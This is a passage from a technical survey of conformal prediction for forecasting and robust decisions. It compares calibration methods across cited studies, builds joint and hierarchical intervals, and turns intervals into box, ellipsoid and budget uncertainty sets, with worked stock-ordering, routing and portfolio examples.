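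Liu and colleagues run many PID controllers with different settings (343 in the simulations) and average their margins, giving more weight to controllers with narrow intervals and few misses. On a year of hourly trips from Washington's bike-share scheme, this reduced the average interval width by 4.8% to 6.6% compared with one standard PID controller, with coverage between 89.6% and 90.0%. On electricity demand from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, the reduction was 1.7% to 3.3%. The advantage over DtACI was smaller and sometimes absent. After sudden jumps in simulated data, coverage over the worst 500 steps averaged 87.3%, slightly below the single controller's 88.8%, so some of the narrowing occurred in the periods when the planner most needed wide intervals.

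The broadest comparison is in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals* (Oancea, 2026), which tests seven methods on 48 economic and financial series, one step ahead, with a 90% coverage target. All seven methods use the same point forecasts.

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage on any series | Series below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 78.1% | 52.4% | 22 |
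| Rolling window | 84.1% | 65.5% | 16 |
| Conformal PID | 82.5% | 65.5% | 20 |
| Strongly adaptive | 86.8% | 75.0% | 5 |
| Adaptive, one step size | 88.4% | 79.5% | 1 |
| Adaptive, several step sizes | 88.3% | 80.8% | 0 |
| Oancea's method | 89.0% | 80.7% | 0 |

The strongly adaptive method runs many copies of the update, each over a different stretch of time. It had the best combined score for width and misses on 32 of the 48 series, but it covered less than 85% of outcomes on 20 of them. A planner who needs the stated coverage would do better with one of the last two methods. Conformal PID's weak result is surprising because it covered about 90% of outcomes in the tests by Liu and colleagues. One likely reason is that their series had thousands of hourly or quarter-hourly observations, while most of Oancea's were monthly, so the controller had little time to settle.

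Oancea's method weights past errors by their age and by how closely conditions at the time resemble current ones, and adds an adaptive error rate. Removing the adaptive rate worsened the combined score by 11.8%. The four kinds of weights together contributed about 6%, most of it from giving older errors less weight. For a shop, plain adaptive conformal inference with recent errors may give most of the benefit.

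Feedback helps only if it arrives in time, and with monthly forecasts made a year ahead, the planner waits twelve months to learn whether today's interval was right. At that horizon, split conformal and the rolling window had the best average ranks on the combined score, ahead of every adaptive method. Even Oancea's method covered only 84.2% of outcomes.

### Decisions that span several periods

A battery operator who sets tomorrow's charging plan tonight relies on 24 hourly forecasts. If each hour's prediction interval has 90% coverage and the errors are independent, the probability that all 24 intervals contain the actual values is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. Real errors tend to move together, which raises this probability, but the hourly guarantees alone don't determine by how much.

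Period-by-period coverage may be enough for an operator who can revise the plan every hour, because that operator mainly needs a reliable interval for the next hour. Joint coverage, the probability that every hour's outcome falls inside its interval, matters when the operator must commit in advance and a single hour outside its interval would make the plan fail.

A Bonferroni correction gives joint coverage by dividing the permitted error rate among the hours. The chance of at least one miss is at most the sum of the separate chances, so if each of 24 intervals has an error rate of 0.1/24, about 0.42%, at least one will miss on at most 10% of days. The smallest usable calibration set then has 24/0.1 − 1 = 239 forecast errors for each hour, which takes nearly eight months to collect.

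If the errors are normal, the correction widens each margin by 74%, from 1.645 to 2.87 standard deviations. This is hardly excessive if the hourly errors are independent, since joint coverage is then 90.5%. If all 24 errors rise and fall together, joint coverage is 99.6% and most of the extra width is unnecessary.

The operator can avoid this waste by calibrating the largest scaled error over the day:

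1. On the training set, estimate a typical error s(h) for each hour *h*.
2. For each calibration day, divide each hour's absolute error by s(h) and keep only the largest of the 24 results.
3. Take the value of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among the *n* days as the threshold *q*.
4. For tomorrow, report each hour's forecast plus or minus q × s(h).

All 24 outcomes fall inside their intervals if and only if the day's largest scaled error is at most *q*, so the usual rank argument gives joint coverage of at least 90%. Each hour's margin is *q* times its typical error. If *q* is 2.5 and the typical error is 2 kilowatts at 04:00 and 10 kilowatts at 18:00, the margins are 5 and 25 kilowatts.

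Each whole day now counts as one data point, so only the days have to be exchangeable, and the hours within a day can depend on one another in any way. Nine calibration days are enough for a finite interval, though the result would be very noisy. The threshold also adapts to the correlation between hours. With normal errors and plenty of data, the margins are about 2.85 standard deviations if the hours are independent and 1.645 if they are perfectly correlated. The method's weakness is its scaling. If s(h) is much too small for one hour, most of the daily maxima come from that hour, and the intervals for the other 23 become too wide.

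Adding up joint intervals can greatly overstate the uncertainty in a total. If hourly errors are independent with a standard deviation of 10 kilowatt-hours, the 24 joint margins add up to about 684 kilowatt-hours, but a 90% margin for the day's total is only about 81. An operator whose plan depends only on the total should calibrate the interval on errors in the total.

Online methods usually aim for coverage at each horizon separately. Wang and Hyndman, in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024), run a separate PID update for each number of steps ahead, using each outcome only once it is known. Separate updates suit errors that grow with the horizon, as they usually do, but don't account for how often an error one step ahead carries over to the next.

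*Optimization-Based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (Li, Menacho and Rodríguez, 2025) chooses the working error rates for all horizons together. Each rate can move within a small band around its usual value, and the method picks the combination that works best on past forecast paths. Li, Menacho and Rodríguez prove that this preserves long-run coverage at each horizon. Compared with ordinary adaptive conformal inference, intervals were 16% smaller for vehicle paths and 10% narrower for flu admissions, but no narrower for electricity demand. Methods that aim for joint coverage across horizons gave much wider intervals on electricity demand. Those from a Bonferroni method were twice as wide as the ordinary adaptive ones, and those from a method that models the dependence between horizons were about 1.5 times as wide.

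### Many related series

A chain with 100 products can pool their scaled errors to get a steadier threshold than each product would have alone. Ten days of records then give 1,000 errors, but these are not independent, because a snowstorm, for example, affects every product on the same day. If the misses of any two products on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 errors estimate the miss rate only as precisely as about 92 independent errors would. The chain should therefore count days as well as errors when it judges whether its calibration set is large enough.

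Joint coverage is also a problem across many series. If 50 products have independent errors, their 90% intervals all contain the actual values on only about one day in 200. Using the largest scaled error as the calibration score works here too, with the maximum taken over products instead of hours.

Some series must add up to another series. A retail chain may forecast 100 units for one shop, 60 for another and, from a separate model, 172 for the two together. Forecasters call such a set of series a hierarchy, and they use reconciliation to make its forecasts add up. The simplest version changes the three forecasts as little as possible, in the least-squares sense. Here it spreads the gap of 12 evenly and gives 104, 64 and 168.

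In *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data*, Principato, Stoltz and colleagues (2025) reconcile the forecasts before calibrating. They compute the reconciled forecasts' errors on the calibration set and form a separate interval for each series. If the errors are independent across cases and follow the same distribution, each series has coverage of at least 1 − α, even if reconciliation made that series' forecast worse. Under mild further conditions on the errors, they prove that reconciliation reduces a weighted sum of the squared interval widths, though individual intervals can get wider.

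The reason for using signed errors is that they add up in the same way as the series. If one shop sells 5 units more than forecast and the other 5 fewer, the error for the total is zero, whereas the absolute errors sum to 10. Because errors can cancel, a planner shouldn't add the shops' bounds to get bounds for the total. If both shops have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 10 units, their 90% margins are 16.4 units each, but the margin for the total is 23.3, well below the 32.9 obtained by adding them.

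Coverage for each series suits a planner who sizes each site separately, as in Principato and colleagues' example of electric-vehicle charging stations. A planner who supplies both shops from one depot's stock needs the interval for the total, and one whose plan depends on all three numbers needs joint coverage.

### Weighting past errors and enlarging the set

Adaptive methods adjust to a change after outcomes fall outside their intervals, but a planner who expects a particular kind of change can prepare for it before that happens.

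Weighting suits covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but demand for given inputs keeps the same distribution. Suppose promotions made up 10% of the shop's calibration days and will make up half of next month. The shop weights each past error by the new frequency of its kind of day divided by the old one, which gives 5 for promotion days and 0.56 for the rest. It then takes the weighted quantile, as in kernel-weighted calibration. If the weights are correct, weighting restores marginal coverage exactly as if the calibration days had come from next month. The quantile is less precise, however, because 100 errors with these weights provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones.

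With many inputs, the planner has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the classifier gives a case probability *p* of being new, the case's weight is proportional to *p*/(1 − *p*). This method needs a sample of inputs from the new period but none of its outcomes.

*Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (Cai, Jiang and Li, 2024) applied this to uncertainty sets in a simulation with an 80% coverage target. After the average of every input shifted, unweighted sets covered 55% of outcomes with four inputs and 42% with eight. Classifier weights raised coverage to 81% and 83%, respectively. The classifier was trained on 4,000 observations of the shifted inputs, far more than most shops would have in the first weeks after a change.

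Input weights can't help if customers start behaving differently on the same kind of day. For label shift, the reverse case, the planner assumes the mix of outcomes has changed but each outcome still comes with the same pattern of inputs. A flu wave, for example, might bring more severe cases to a hospital while severe cases look the same as before. Cai and colleagues estimate weights here too, but this takes more computation. Neither assumption fits a shop when a rival has opened next door and the forecaster hasn't accounted for it.

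Enlarging the set requires a limit on the size of the change but no knowledge of its direction. Aolaritei, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow for both small movements in all outcomes and arbitrary changes in a small fraction of them. Suppose the shop assumes that any error may grow by up to 3 units and that a further 5% of days may turn out completely differently. It can protect 90% coverage by taking the margin for 95% and adding 3. With the 19 calibration errors, the margin rises from 23 to 34. If the fraction of completely different days could reach 10%, no finite margin would guarantee 90% coverage without further assumptions.

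Guarding against shifts in every direction can make decisions overly cautious. Cai and colleagues give an example in which a planner can take either side of an uncertain cost or stay out. As the shift makes costs more clearly positive, the right choice becomes easier, and a planner with correct weights stays out less often. A planner who guards against all shifts of the same size stays out more often, because the larger set includes shifts in the opposite direction.

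The shop has to choose the size of the enlargement by judgement or from earlier changes. It could compare its errors each December with those of the preceding autumn and allow for the largest difference it has seen. That would protect it against another ordinary Christmas, but errors in the first year of a new kind of disruption could still exceed the allowance.

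## Turning intervals into an uncertainty set and solving

After calibration, the planner has an interval, or a joint set for several quantities, and still has to choose a decision. Let *x* be the decision, *d* the uncertain outcome and *S* the uncertainty set, which leaves *U* free for the upper end of an interval. The decision has a cost c(x, d) and may have to respect limits gᵢ(x, d) ≤ bᵢ, such as the capacity of a van. The robust problem is to

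minimise *t* over *x* and *t*, subject to c(x, d) ≤ t and every gᵢ(x, d) ≤ bᵢ, for all *d* in *S*.

At the solution, *t* equals the worst-case cost over the set. Because the cost is written as another constraint, the same argument applies to both the cost and the limits.

### How coverage becomes a guarantee about the decision

Suppose *S* contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α, and the planner fixes *x* before seeing the outcome. If the outcome falls in *S*, all the constraints hold, because the planner enforced them for every value in *S*. All the constraints therefore hold with probability at least 1 − α. The probability may be higher, since they may also hold for some outcomes outside *S*. Zhao and colleagues prove their guarantee this way.

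The argument rests on a single event, so it covers all the constraints at once, and a planner with 500 constraints doesn't have to divide the error rate among them. However, *S* must contain all the uncertain quantities together, and separate 90% intervals don't ensure that. The argument also works for any *x* that meets the constraints, so a planner who stops the solver early at such an *x* still has the guarantee, even if the solution isn't optimal.

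The guarantee depends on the interval's actual coverage. If the ride-hailing company uses a global interval that covers only 80% of busy hours, its constraints may fail in one busy hour out of five. However, constraints can also hold well outside *S*, so a 90% guarantee often requires less than 90% coverage.

### Solving the stock example

The shop pays 1 for each unsold unit and 3 for each missing one. Suppose its interval for tomorrow's demand runs from *L* to *U*. For any order *a* between them, the cost is highest at one of the two ends. If demand is *L*, the shop has a − L units left over. If demand is *U*, it is U − a units short and pays 3(U − a). Raising the order increases the first cost and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is lowest where they are equal:

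a − L = 3(U − a), which gives a = (L + 3U)/4.

The worst cost is then 3(U − L)/4. For an interval from 80 to 120, the shop should order 110, and its worst cost is 30. A conservative interval from 40 to 160 raises the order to 130 and the worst cost to 90.

| Order | Basis | Worst cost, demand 80 to 120 | Worst cost, demand 40 to 160 | Cost if demand is 105 | Cost if demand is 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
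| 100 | Point forecast | 60 | 180 | 15 | 105 |
| 110 | Interval from 80 to 120 | 30 | 150 | 5 | 75 |
| 130 | Interval from 40 to 160 | 50 | 90 | 25 | 15 |

Ordering 110 halves the worst cost on the narrower interval compared with ordering the forecast amount. It costs 10 more when demand is 100 or less, but it costs less once demand exceeds 102.5. The wide interval leads to an order of 130, which costs less than ordering 110 only on days of very high demand, above 115.

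If the interval from 80 to 120 has 90% coverage, an order of 110 costs at most 30 on at least 90% of days. The share of days on which the cost is at most 30 equals the interval's coverage, because the cost is at most 30 exactly when demand is between 80 and 120.

With a cost of *h* per unsold unit and *p* per missing unit, the robust order is (hL + pU)/(h + p). This order is a fraction p/(h + p) of the way from *L* to *U*, known as the critical fractile, which is three quarters for this shop. The same order minimises average cost if demand is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval.

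### When average cost matters more than the worst case

A shop that places an order every day usually cares about its average cost. The best order is then the 75% quantile of demand, which can't be determined from a two-sided interval alone. Suppose demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 80 to 90 on nine days out of ten and is 120 on the other day. The interval from 80 to 120 contains every outcome, so the robust order is 110, with an average cost of 25.5. The 75% quantile is only about 88, and ordering that amount costs 13 on average, although the cost is about 95 on days when demand is 120.

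The two orders can also be close. If demand is normally distributed and the interval from 80 to 120 has 90% coverage, the 75% quantile is 108, just below the robust order of 110. The gap depends on the coverage target, since a 99% interval would raise the robust order to about 116 but leave the 75% quantile at 108. The two orders are equal at a target of about 82% for this shop, and at 93% for a shop where each unit short costs 19 times as much as each unsold unit. These figures would change with a different demand distribution.

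It makes more sense to calibrate the quantile itself. Cao (2024), in *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification*, gives a one-sided version of split conformal prediction that does this. For the shop, it works as follows:

1. On the training set, fit a model that predicts the 75% quantile of demand.
2. For each calibration day, subtract the predicted quantile from actual demand and keep the sign.
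3. Take the signed error of rank ⌈(n + 1) × 0.75⌉.
4. Add this error to tomorrow's predicted quantile and order the result.

With 19 calibration days, the rank is 15. If the model predicts 106 for tomorrow and the 15th smallest error is 3, the shop orders 109. By the usual rank argument, the order is enough with probability at least 75%. This level requires at least three calibration errors, compared with nine for a 90% interval.

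The correction also minimises average cost among those that add the same number of units *t* to every prediction. By the reasoning that made the 75% quantile the best order, average cost is lowest when demand is at or below the order on 75% of days, so the best *t* is the 75% quantile of the signed errors. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* that this holds for any forecaster, however bad. Their result applies to the true quantile of the errors, which a calibration set only estimates.

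A constant shift can't correct errors that go in different directions. If the model is 10 units too low at weekends and 4 too high on weekdays, a single correction makes one of the two worse. Cao therefore trains the model on all the data but calibrates each prediction only on a neighbourhood of similar cases, choosing the neighbourhood size that gives the lowest newsvendor cost on held-out data. Cao also bounds how far the probability of having enough stock can deviate from its target for a particular set of inputs. The bound assumes limits on how quickly the bias changes between similar cases and on how demand is distributed near the quantile.

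In simulations with 2,000 observations, Cao calibrated on the 50 nearest cases. In one of two settings, this cut the cost at the 75% quantile by about 9% for gradient boosting and 13.5% for linear quantile regression. The largest reductions were 38.6% in the simulations, for a neural network predicting the 25% quantile, and 47.3% on hourly bike rentals in Washington. The models that improved this much were probably badly biased before calibration, so a shop with a good quantile model should expect a much smaller reduction.

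Cao also gives a confidence interval for the quantile, which shows how uncertain the best order is and can narrow as the shop collects more data.

In a supply chain, a shop might draw on a depot, which draws on a central warehouse, so their stock levels need to work together. Yang and colleagues set the levels one after another. Each later level is a quantile of cumulative demand, calculated from only the calibration cases where the earlier stocks were sufficient. For example, two stages at 90% each give an 81% chance that both are sufficient.

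Each stage needs its own calibration data, because the cases used to set the first stock level are not exchangeable with a new case when the planner calibrates the second. In a three-stage simulation, all the stocks were sufficient in 81.98% of cases, against a target of 81.82%. The average cost was 5.5% lower than with a Bonferroni correction.

### Boxes, ellipsoids and budgets

When several quantities are uncertain, the planner has to choose the set's shape as well as its size. The conformity score determines the shape, and the conformal threshold *q* sets the size.

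Suppose a van carries xⱼ crates of product *j*, each with an uncertain weight dⱼ, and the total weight must not exceed *b*. The forecast weight is fⱼ, and sⱼ is a typical error for product *j*, estimated on the training set. A scaled error is dⱼ − fⱼ divided by sⱼ. The total forecast weight is f·x, *e* is the vector of unscaled errors, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how the errors vary together. The weight limit must hold for every combination of weights in the uncertainty set *S*, which gives an infinite number of conditions. For each of three common shapes of *S*, a single formula for the largest total weight replaces all of these conditions.

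| Shape | Score | Largest total weight over the set | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Largest absolute scaled error | f·x + q × (sum of all sⱼxⱼ) | Linear program |
| Ellipsoid | √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e) | f·x + q√(xᵀΣx) | Second-order cone program |
| Budget | Sum of absolute scaled errors | f·x + q × (largest sⱼxⱼ) | Linear program |

In a box, each weight can reach its upper end independently of the others, so the worst case puts all of them there. In a budget set, the errors share one limit, and the worst case uses all of it on the product where it adds the most weight. For the ellipsoid, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the errors can add at most √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e) × √(xᵀΣx), and the first factor is at most *q* inside the set. The square root makes the problem a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

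A planner cannot compare the shapes by their thresholds. Suppose the demand forecasts for ten products have independent, normally distributed errors, each with a standard deviation of 10 units, and every set has 90% joint coverage. The table shows how far demand can exceed its forecast within each set.

| Shape | Threshold *q* | Allowance for total demand | Allowance for any one product |
|---|---|---|---|
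| Box | 2.56 | 256 units | 26 units |
| Ellipsoid | 4.00 | 126 units | 40 units |
| Budget | 10.5 | 105 units | 105 units |

If all ten products share one storeroom, the budget set requires the least spare space and the box requires more than twice as much. If each product has its own shelf, the box works best and the budget set is far too cautious. If the ten errors always rise and fall together, all three shapes allow about 164 units for the total, but the box allows only 16 for each product while the budget set allows 164.

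A box suits separate limits on each quantity, or errors that tend to move in the same direction. A budget set suits decisions that depend on totals when only a few quantities are likely to have large errors at once. An ellipsoid suits errors with stable correlations, but for ten products the planner must estimate 55 variances and covariances.

The shape can also change how a planner spreads risk. Johnstone and Cox give an example in which a planner must divide one unit of activity between two uncertain costs, each with mean zero and variance one, whose correlation is 0.5. Over their ellipsoid, an equal split has a worst-case cost of 1.73, while a split of 0.1 and 0.9 has a worst-case cost of about 1.91. Over a box with equal sides, both costs can reach their maximum together, so every split has the same worst-case cost and the planner has no reason to diversify.

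The formulas apply when the uncertain quantities enter linearly, but the shop's cost has a kink where demand equals the order. Zhao and colleagues handle this in their grocery model by giving each of seven days its own worst-case cost and minimising the sum. This keeps the problem easy to solve but can overstate the worst total, because the worst cases for different days may not be able to happen together.

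For example, suppose the shop sells two products, each with a forecast of 100, and their absolute errors add up to at most 20. Treating the products separately gives an order of 110 and a worst-case cost of 30 for each, or 60 in total. But if one product's error is 20, the other sells exactly 100 units and costs only 10, so the worst-case total is actually 40. In this example the orders are right and only the total of 60 is too high, but in general the orders can differ too.

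A planner who tries all three shapes on the calibration set and keeps the one with the lowest cost loses the coverage guarantee, as does a planner who chooses a forecaster on that set. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by splitting the held-out data into three parts. They set provisional thresholds on the first, compare the shapes' worst-case costs on the second, and recalibrate the chosen shape on the third. The budget set had the lowest cost in their grocery data.

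### Predict-then-calibrate

The shapes above use the same typical errors for every case. *Predict-then-Calibrate* (Sun, Liu and Li, 2023) lets the set's size vary with the inputs. The paper studies linear programs with uncertain costs, such as finding the cheapest route when the cost of each road is unknown. The forecaster is fixed, and the planner divides the held-out data into two parts.

For a box, the first part trains a model to predict a quantile of each road's absolute error from the inputs. The second part gives a single multiplier, the smallest for which the boxes contain the required share of actual cost vectors. This works like the battery operator's calibration of the largest scaled error, except that the margins vary with the inputs. For an ellipsoid, the first part trains a model to predict the overall size of the error and estimates a covariance matrix, and the second part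 again gives the multiplier.

The coverage comes entirely from the multiplier, through the usual split conformal guarantee. This guarantee holds even if the error models are poor or the forecaster was trained on data from a different distribution, as long as the held-out data follow the same distribution as the new cases. By the transfer argument, there is then at least the target probability that the chosen route costs no more than its calculated worst case.

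The box version is especially easy to solve. Since a route can't use a road a negative number of times, the worst case puts every road at its upper bound. The driver can enter those upper bounds into an ordinary route planner. If one route has a forecast of 60 minutes with a margin of 5, and another has a forecast of 55 with a margin of 20, the planner will choose the first because its worst case is 65 minutes rather than 75. However, the driver is then preparing for delays on every road at once. An ellipsoid can avoid this but needs a different solver.

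Sun and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated grid with 40 roads. They measured the cost that a route stays within with a given probability. At a probability of 90%, this cost averaged 1,769 for the box, 1,843 for the input-dependent ellipsoid, 2,059 for a method based on the nearest past cases, 2,291 for the better of two deep-learning methods, and 2,598 for an ellipsoid that ignored the inputs. At a 90% coverage target, the box covered 88% and the input-dependent ellipsoid covered 91%. At an 85% target, the box covered only 79%, a larger shortfall than 500 independent trials would usually produce by chance.

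Coverage alone doesn't make a set useful. In another example from Sun and colleagues, a planner can buy one unit, sell one unit or stay out. The sign of the unknown cost is always clear from the input, so staying out is never the best choice. The set in this example is built around the best possible forecast and has exactly the target coverage, but its width adapts poorly to the input. When the forecast is close to zero, the set includes both positive and negative costs, and the robust decision is to stay out. This happens in about 8% of cases at a 90% coverage target and 18% at a 99% target.

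### Sets made of several pieces

Boxes and ellipsoids are convex, so they contain every point on the line between any two of their points. The set of possible outcomes may not be convex. On a hot day a kiosk might sell 150 ice creams and 50 soups, and on a cold day the reverse. If the forecaster can't tell which kind of day is coming, a box that covers both must also include 150 of each, which never happens.

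In *Conformal Contextual Robust Optimization*, Patel, Rayan and Tewari (2024) build the set from several balls instead. A generative model draws random possible outcomes for the given inputs, and the score is the distance from the actual outcome to the nearest draw. After calibration, the set is the union of the balls of radius *q* around the draws.

The solver finds the worst outcome in each ball and takes the worst of these. It then adjusts the decision slightly to reduce the cost at that outcome and repeats. The work in each round grows in proportion to the number of balls, but the number of rounds doesn't. More balls usually make the total volume smaller, up to a point. Patel and colleagues estimate the volume on separate data and stop adding balls when the volume levels off, which happened at around ten balls in most of their tests.

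For the kiosk, balls of radius 5 around the two patterns of sales give a worst-case total of about 207 items, while a box around both balls gives 310. An ellipsoid could also do well, because the two products' sales are negatively correlated. Separate balls help more when there are three or more patterns that don't lie close to a line or an ellipse.

Gaps in a set don't always change the decision. If demand for one product is either 45 to 55 or 145 to 155, the shop's worst cost still occurs at 45 or 155, so it orders 127.5 with or without the gap. The same is true for any cost that is linear in the uncertain quantities, because the worst case over a set equals the worst case over the smallest convex set that contains it. For such costs, separate pieces help only when they shrink that convex set, as they do for the kiosk's total.

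### What protection costs

A larger set gives more protection but raises the worst-case cost. Zhao and colleagues bound this increase by comparing the worst cost of the robust decision with the cost of the best decision in hindsight. Consider first a problem in which only the cost is uncertain, with a score that is a proper distance. Let x* be the decision that would have been best if the planner had known the outcome, and let its sensitivity be the most that its cost can change per unit of score within the set. If the outcome falls in the set, the argument runs as follows:

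1. The robust decision has the lowest worst cost, so its worst cost is no higher than that of x*.
2. The outcome and every other point in the set lie within *q* of the forecast, so they lie within 2*q* of each other.
3. The worst cost of x* is therefore at most 2*q* × sensitivity above what x* actually costs.

Together, these steps give

worst cost of the robust decision − best cost in hindsight ≤ 2 × q × sensitivity.

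The outcome falls in the set with probability at least 1 − α, so the bound holds with at least that probability. For the shop's interval from 80 to 120, *q* is 20 and each missing unit costs 3, so the bound is 120. The actual worst-case difference is 30, because the robust order costs at most 30 and a shop with perfect foresight pays nothing. The bound is four times too high, but both figures are proportional to *q*, so tripling *q* to 60 also triples the actual difference to 90.

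Uncertain constraints add a similar term, which weights each constraint's sensitivity by its shadow price. The shadow price is how much the worst cost would fall if the planner relaxed the limit by one unit. Suppose a van can carry 1,000 kilograms and each parcel earns 1. The forecast weight is 10 kilograms per parcel, and the set runs from 9 to 11. Ignoring fractions of a parcel, the robust load is 90.9 parcels. If the parcels weigh 10 kilograms, the van could have carried 100, so protection loses 9.1 in earnings. The shadow price is 1/11 per kilogram, and an extra kilogram per parcel adds 100 kilograms to the best load of 100 parcels, so the bound on the loss is 2 × 1 × 100/11, or 18.2. Zhao and colleagues also give a sharper bound for linear problems, which here equals the true loss of 9.1.

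The bound for constraints requires a convex problem that satisfies a standard duality condition. An earlier result by Patel and colleagues covers only uncertain costs and uses the set's diameter, the largest distance between any two of its points, in place of 2*q*. Their result is therefore uninformative for a set of small balls far apart, even if the balls' total volume is tiny.

A planner can reduce the bound by using a more accurate forecaster, which lowers *q*, or a score that more tightly limits the errors the decision is most sensitive to. Changing the score's units doesn't change the bound, because doubling the units halves *q* but doubles the sensitivity.

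The higher the coverage target, the more it costs to raise it further. For problems in which only the cost is uncertain, Zhao and colleagues prove that the rate at which the worst cost rises with coverage equals the rate at which it rises with *q*, divided by the density of the scores at the threshold. Large errors are rare, so the density is low there and *q* must grow a lot to include a few more of them. If the shop's errors are normal and a 90% interval runs from 80 to 120, its worst cost is 30. This rises to 36 at 95% coverage, 47 at 99% and 60 at 99.9%. Each extra percentage point of coverage adds about 1.1 to the worst cost between 90% and 95%, 2.8 between 95% and 99%, and 14 between 99% and 99.9%.

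## Calibrating for the decision instead of for coverage

A van loaded to stay within its weight limit for parcels of 9 to 11 kilograms will also stay within it if the parcels weigh 8. That weight falls outside the uncertainty set and counts as a miss, but the van is not overloaded. Coverage is therefore sufficient to protect a decision but not necessary, and a planner who insists on 90% coverage may get a decision that is safe far more than 90% of the time and more conservative than a 90% target requires.

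*Conformal Robustness Control* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk certificate as the worst cost that the planner calculates over the set, and robustness as the probability that the actual cost is no higher than the certificate. In the paper's example, an investor divides money between two assets with uncertain returns and wants to limit the loss. A circular set with 90% coverage gave 98% robustness and a certificate of 1.93. A smaller circle, chosen for 90% robustness, covered only 56% of outcomes, but the certificate fell to 1.25 and the actual loss fell from 0.32 to 0.17.

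The circle covers forecast errors in every direction. Once the portfolio is fixed, however, the loss depends only on a weighted sum of the two returns, and the investor is hurt only when that sum is unexpectedly low. If the errors are normal and the set extends *q* standard deviations in every direction, robustness is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *q*. Coverage requires the whole vector of errors to be inside the set, which becomes less likely with each added quantity. The table applies this calculation, which Hu and colleagues give for any number of assets.

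| Uncertain quantities | Robustness at 90% coverage | Coverage at 90% robustness | Ratio of the two sets' widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 80% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98% | 56% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 10% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 99.997% | 0.2% | 3.1 |

The last row matches the earlier example of ten products in one storeroom, where an ellipsoid with 90% coverage allowed for 126 units of demand above the forecast. Total demand would exceed the forecast by more than that on about three days in 100,000. An allowance of 41 units would be enough on 90% of days.

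Calibrating for coverage isn't always wasteful. The one-product shop's cost stays within the certificate only when demand is inside the interval, so coverage and robustness are equal.

### The waste comes from the set's shape

The storeroom could also use a set that limits only total demand, to at most 41 units above the forecast. This set has 90% coverage and a worst case of 41 units, with no waste because its shape fits the decision.

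Shayan Kiyani and co-authors proved a general version of this in 2025, which Hu and colleagues restate. Consider a planner who chooses a decision and a cost limit for each set of inputs. The actual cost must stay within the limit with probability at least 90%, and the planner wants the average limit to be as low as possible. With only one set of inputs, this amounts to minimising the 90% quantile of the cost. The theorem states that the planner can still achieve the lowest average limit by using a prediction set with 90% coverage and choosing the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over that set, provided the set can take any shape.

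The proof starts from the planner's best policy, which names a decision and a cost limit for each input. The uncertainty set then consists of all outcomes for which that decision costs no more than the limit. The policy keeps the cost within the limit with probability at least 90%, so the set contains the actual outcome with at least that probability. The named decision's worst cost over the set is at most the limit, and so is the robust decision's, since the robust decision minimizes the worst cost. Conversely, any set with 90% coverage gives a decision and a limit that meet the planner's requirement.

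Boxes and ellipsoids lose this equivalence because they can't extend indefinitely in the harmless directions. Finding the ideal set is also hard. Kiyani and co-authors' method finds the decision with the lowest loss quantile by checking every option, which works for a short list of medical treatments but not for a continuous choice such as a portfolio. Hu and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-asset problem using grids of decisions and outcomes. With 11 possible portfolios, the certificate fell from 1.73 to 1.58 as the outcome grid became finer, compared with 1.38 for Hu and colleagues' own method. The best fixed portfolio has a 90% loss quantile of about 1.38, so the grid probably explains most of the difference.

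The theorem applies to planners who care about a quantile, which leaves out several common types:

- A shop that wants a low average cost needs a quantile of demand, not of cost.
- Some planners care how bad the worst days are. Suppose one portfolio loses at most 2% on nine days out of ten and 3% on the tenth, while another loses at most 1.9% on nine days and 40% on the tenth. A planner who looks only at the 90% quantile prefers the second.
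- Others need protection for every kind of case. The theorem minimises an average limit, so the best policy may use up its permitted misses where protection costs most. If the ride-hailing company's worst cost is proportional to its margin, the lowest average certificate comes from the uneven margins described earlier, which protect busy hours less than quiet ones.

### Calibrating the cost, the regret or the violations

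A planner who keeps a convenient shape can still drop the coverage requirement. Hu and colleagues choose the parameters of a box or ellipsoid by solving

minimise the average certificate over past cases, subject to the actual cost being within the certificate in at least 1 − α of them.

The share of cases in the constraint jumps whenever a case crosses the threshold, so it has no useful gradient. The method replaces each jump with a smooth curve and adds a penalty for falling short of the target. The algorithm then alternates between improving the set and adjusting the penalty. The resulting robustness can fall short of the target by an amount of order √(*d* ln *n*/*n*) for *n* cases and *d* parameters, which gives little assurance when the set comes from a large neural network, because *d* is then large.

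An optional recalibration step removes this shortfall. It resembles full conformal prediction:

1. Train the set on one part of the data and keep the rest for calibration.
2. Suppose that the new case has a particular outcome, and add it to the calibration cases.
3. Find the smallest enlargement of the set for which at least 1 − α of these cases, including the new one, have costs within their certificates.
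4. Keep the supposed outcome if its own cost is within its certificate at that enlargement.
5. Repeat for every candidate outcome, then choose the decision with the best worst case over those kept.

If the data are exchangeable, robustness is at least 1 − α. However, the proof shows that the kept outcomes include the actual one with that probability, so the exact guarantee also entails coverage of at least 1 − α. In a simulation with 1,500 cases and a 90% target, the trained set had 59.8% coverage, 89.5% robustness and an average certificate of 8.66. Recalibration raised coverage to 90.5% and the average certificate to 9.41. Recalibrating a set not trained for the decision gave an average certificate of 9.58, so recalibrating for the exact guarantee removed about four fifths of the benefit of training.

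The main experiments use the version without recalibration. Hu and colleagues repeatedly drew 15 stocks from a pool of 64 and built portfolios from daily US data for 2012 to 2020. The table shows their results for a 90% target. Losses are in per cent per day, and negative values are gains.

| Set | Calibrated for | Robustness | Certificate | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Coverage | 99.9% | 3.79 | −0.051 |
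| Box | Robustness | 90.9% | 1.16 | −0.055 |
| Ellipsoid | Coverage | 99.9% | 6.35 | −0.069 |
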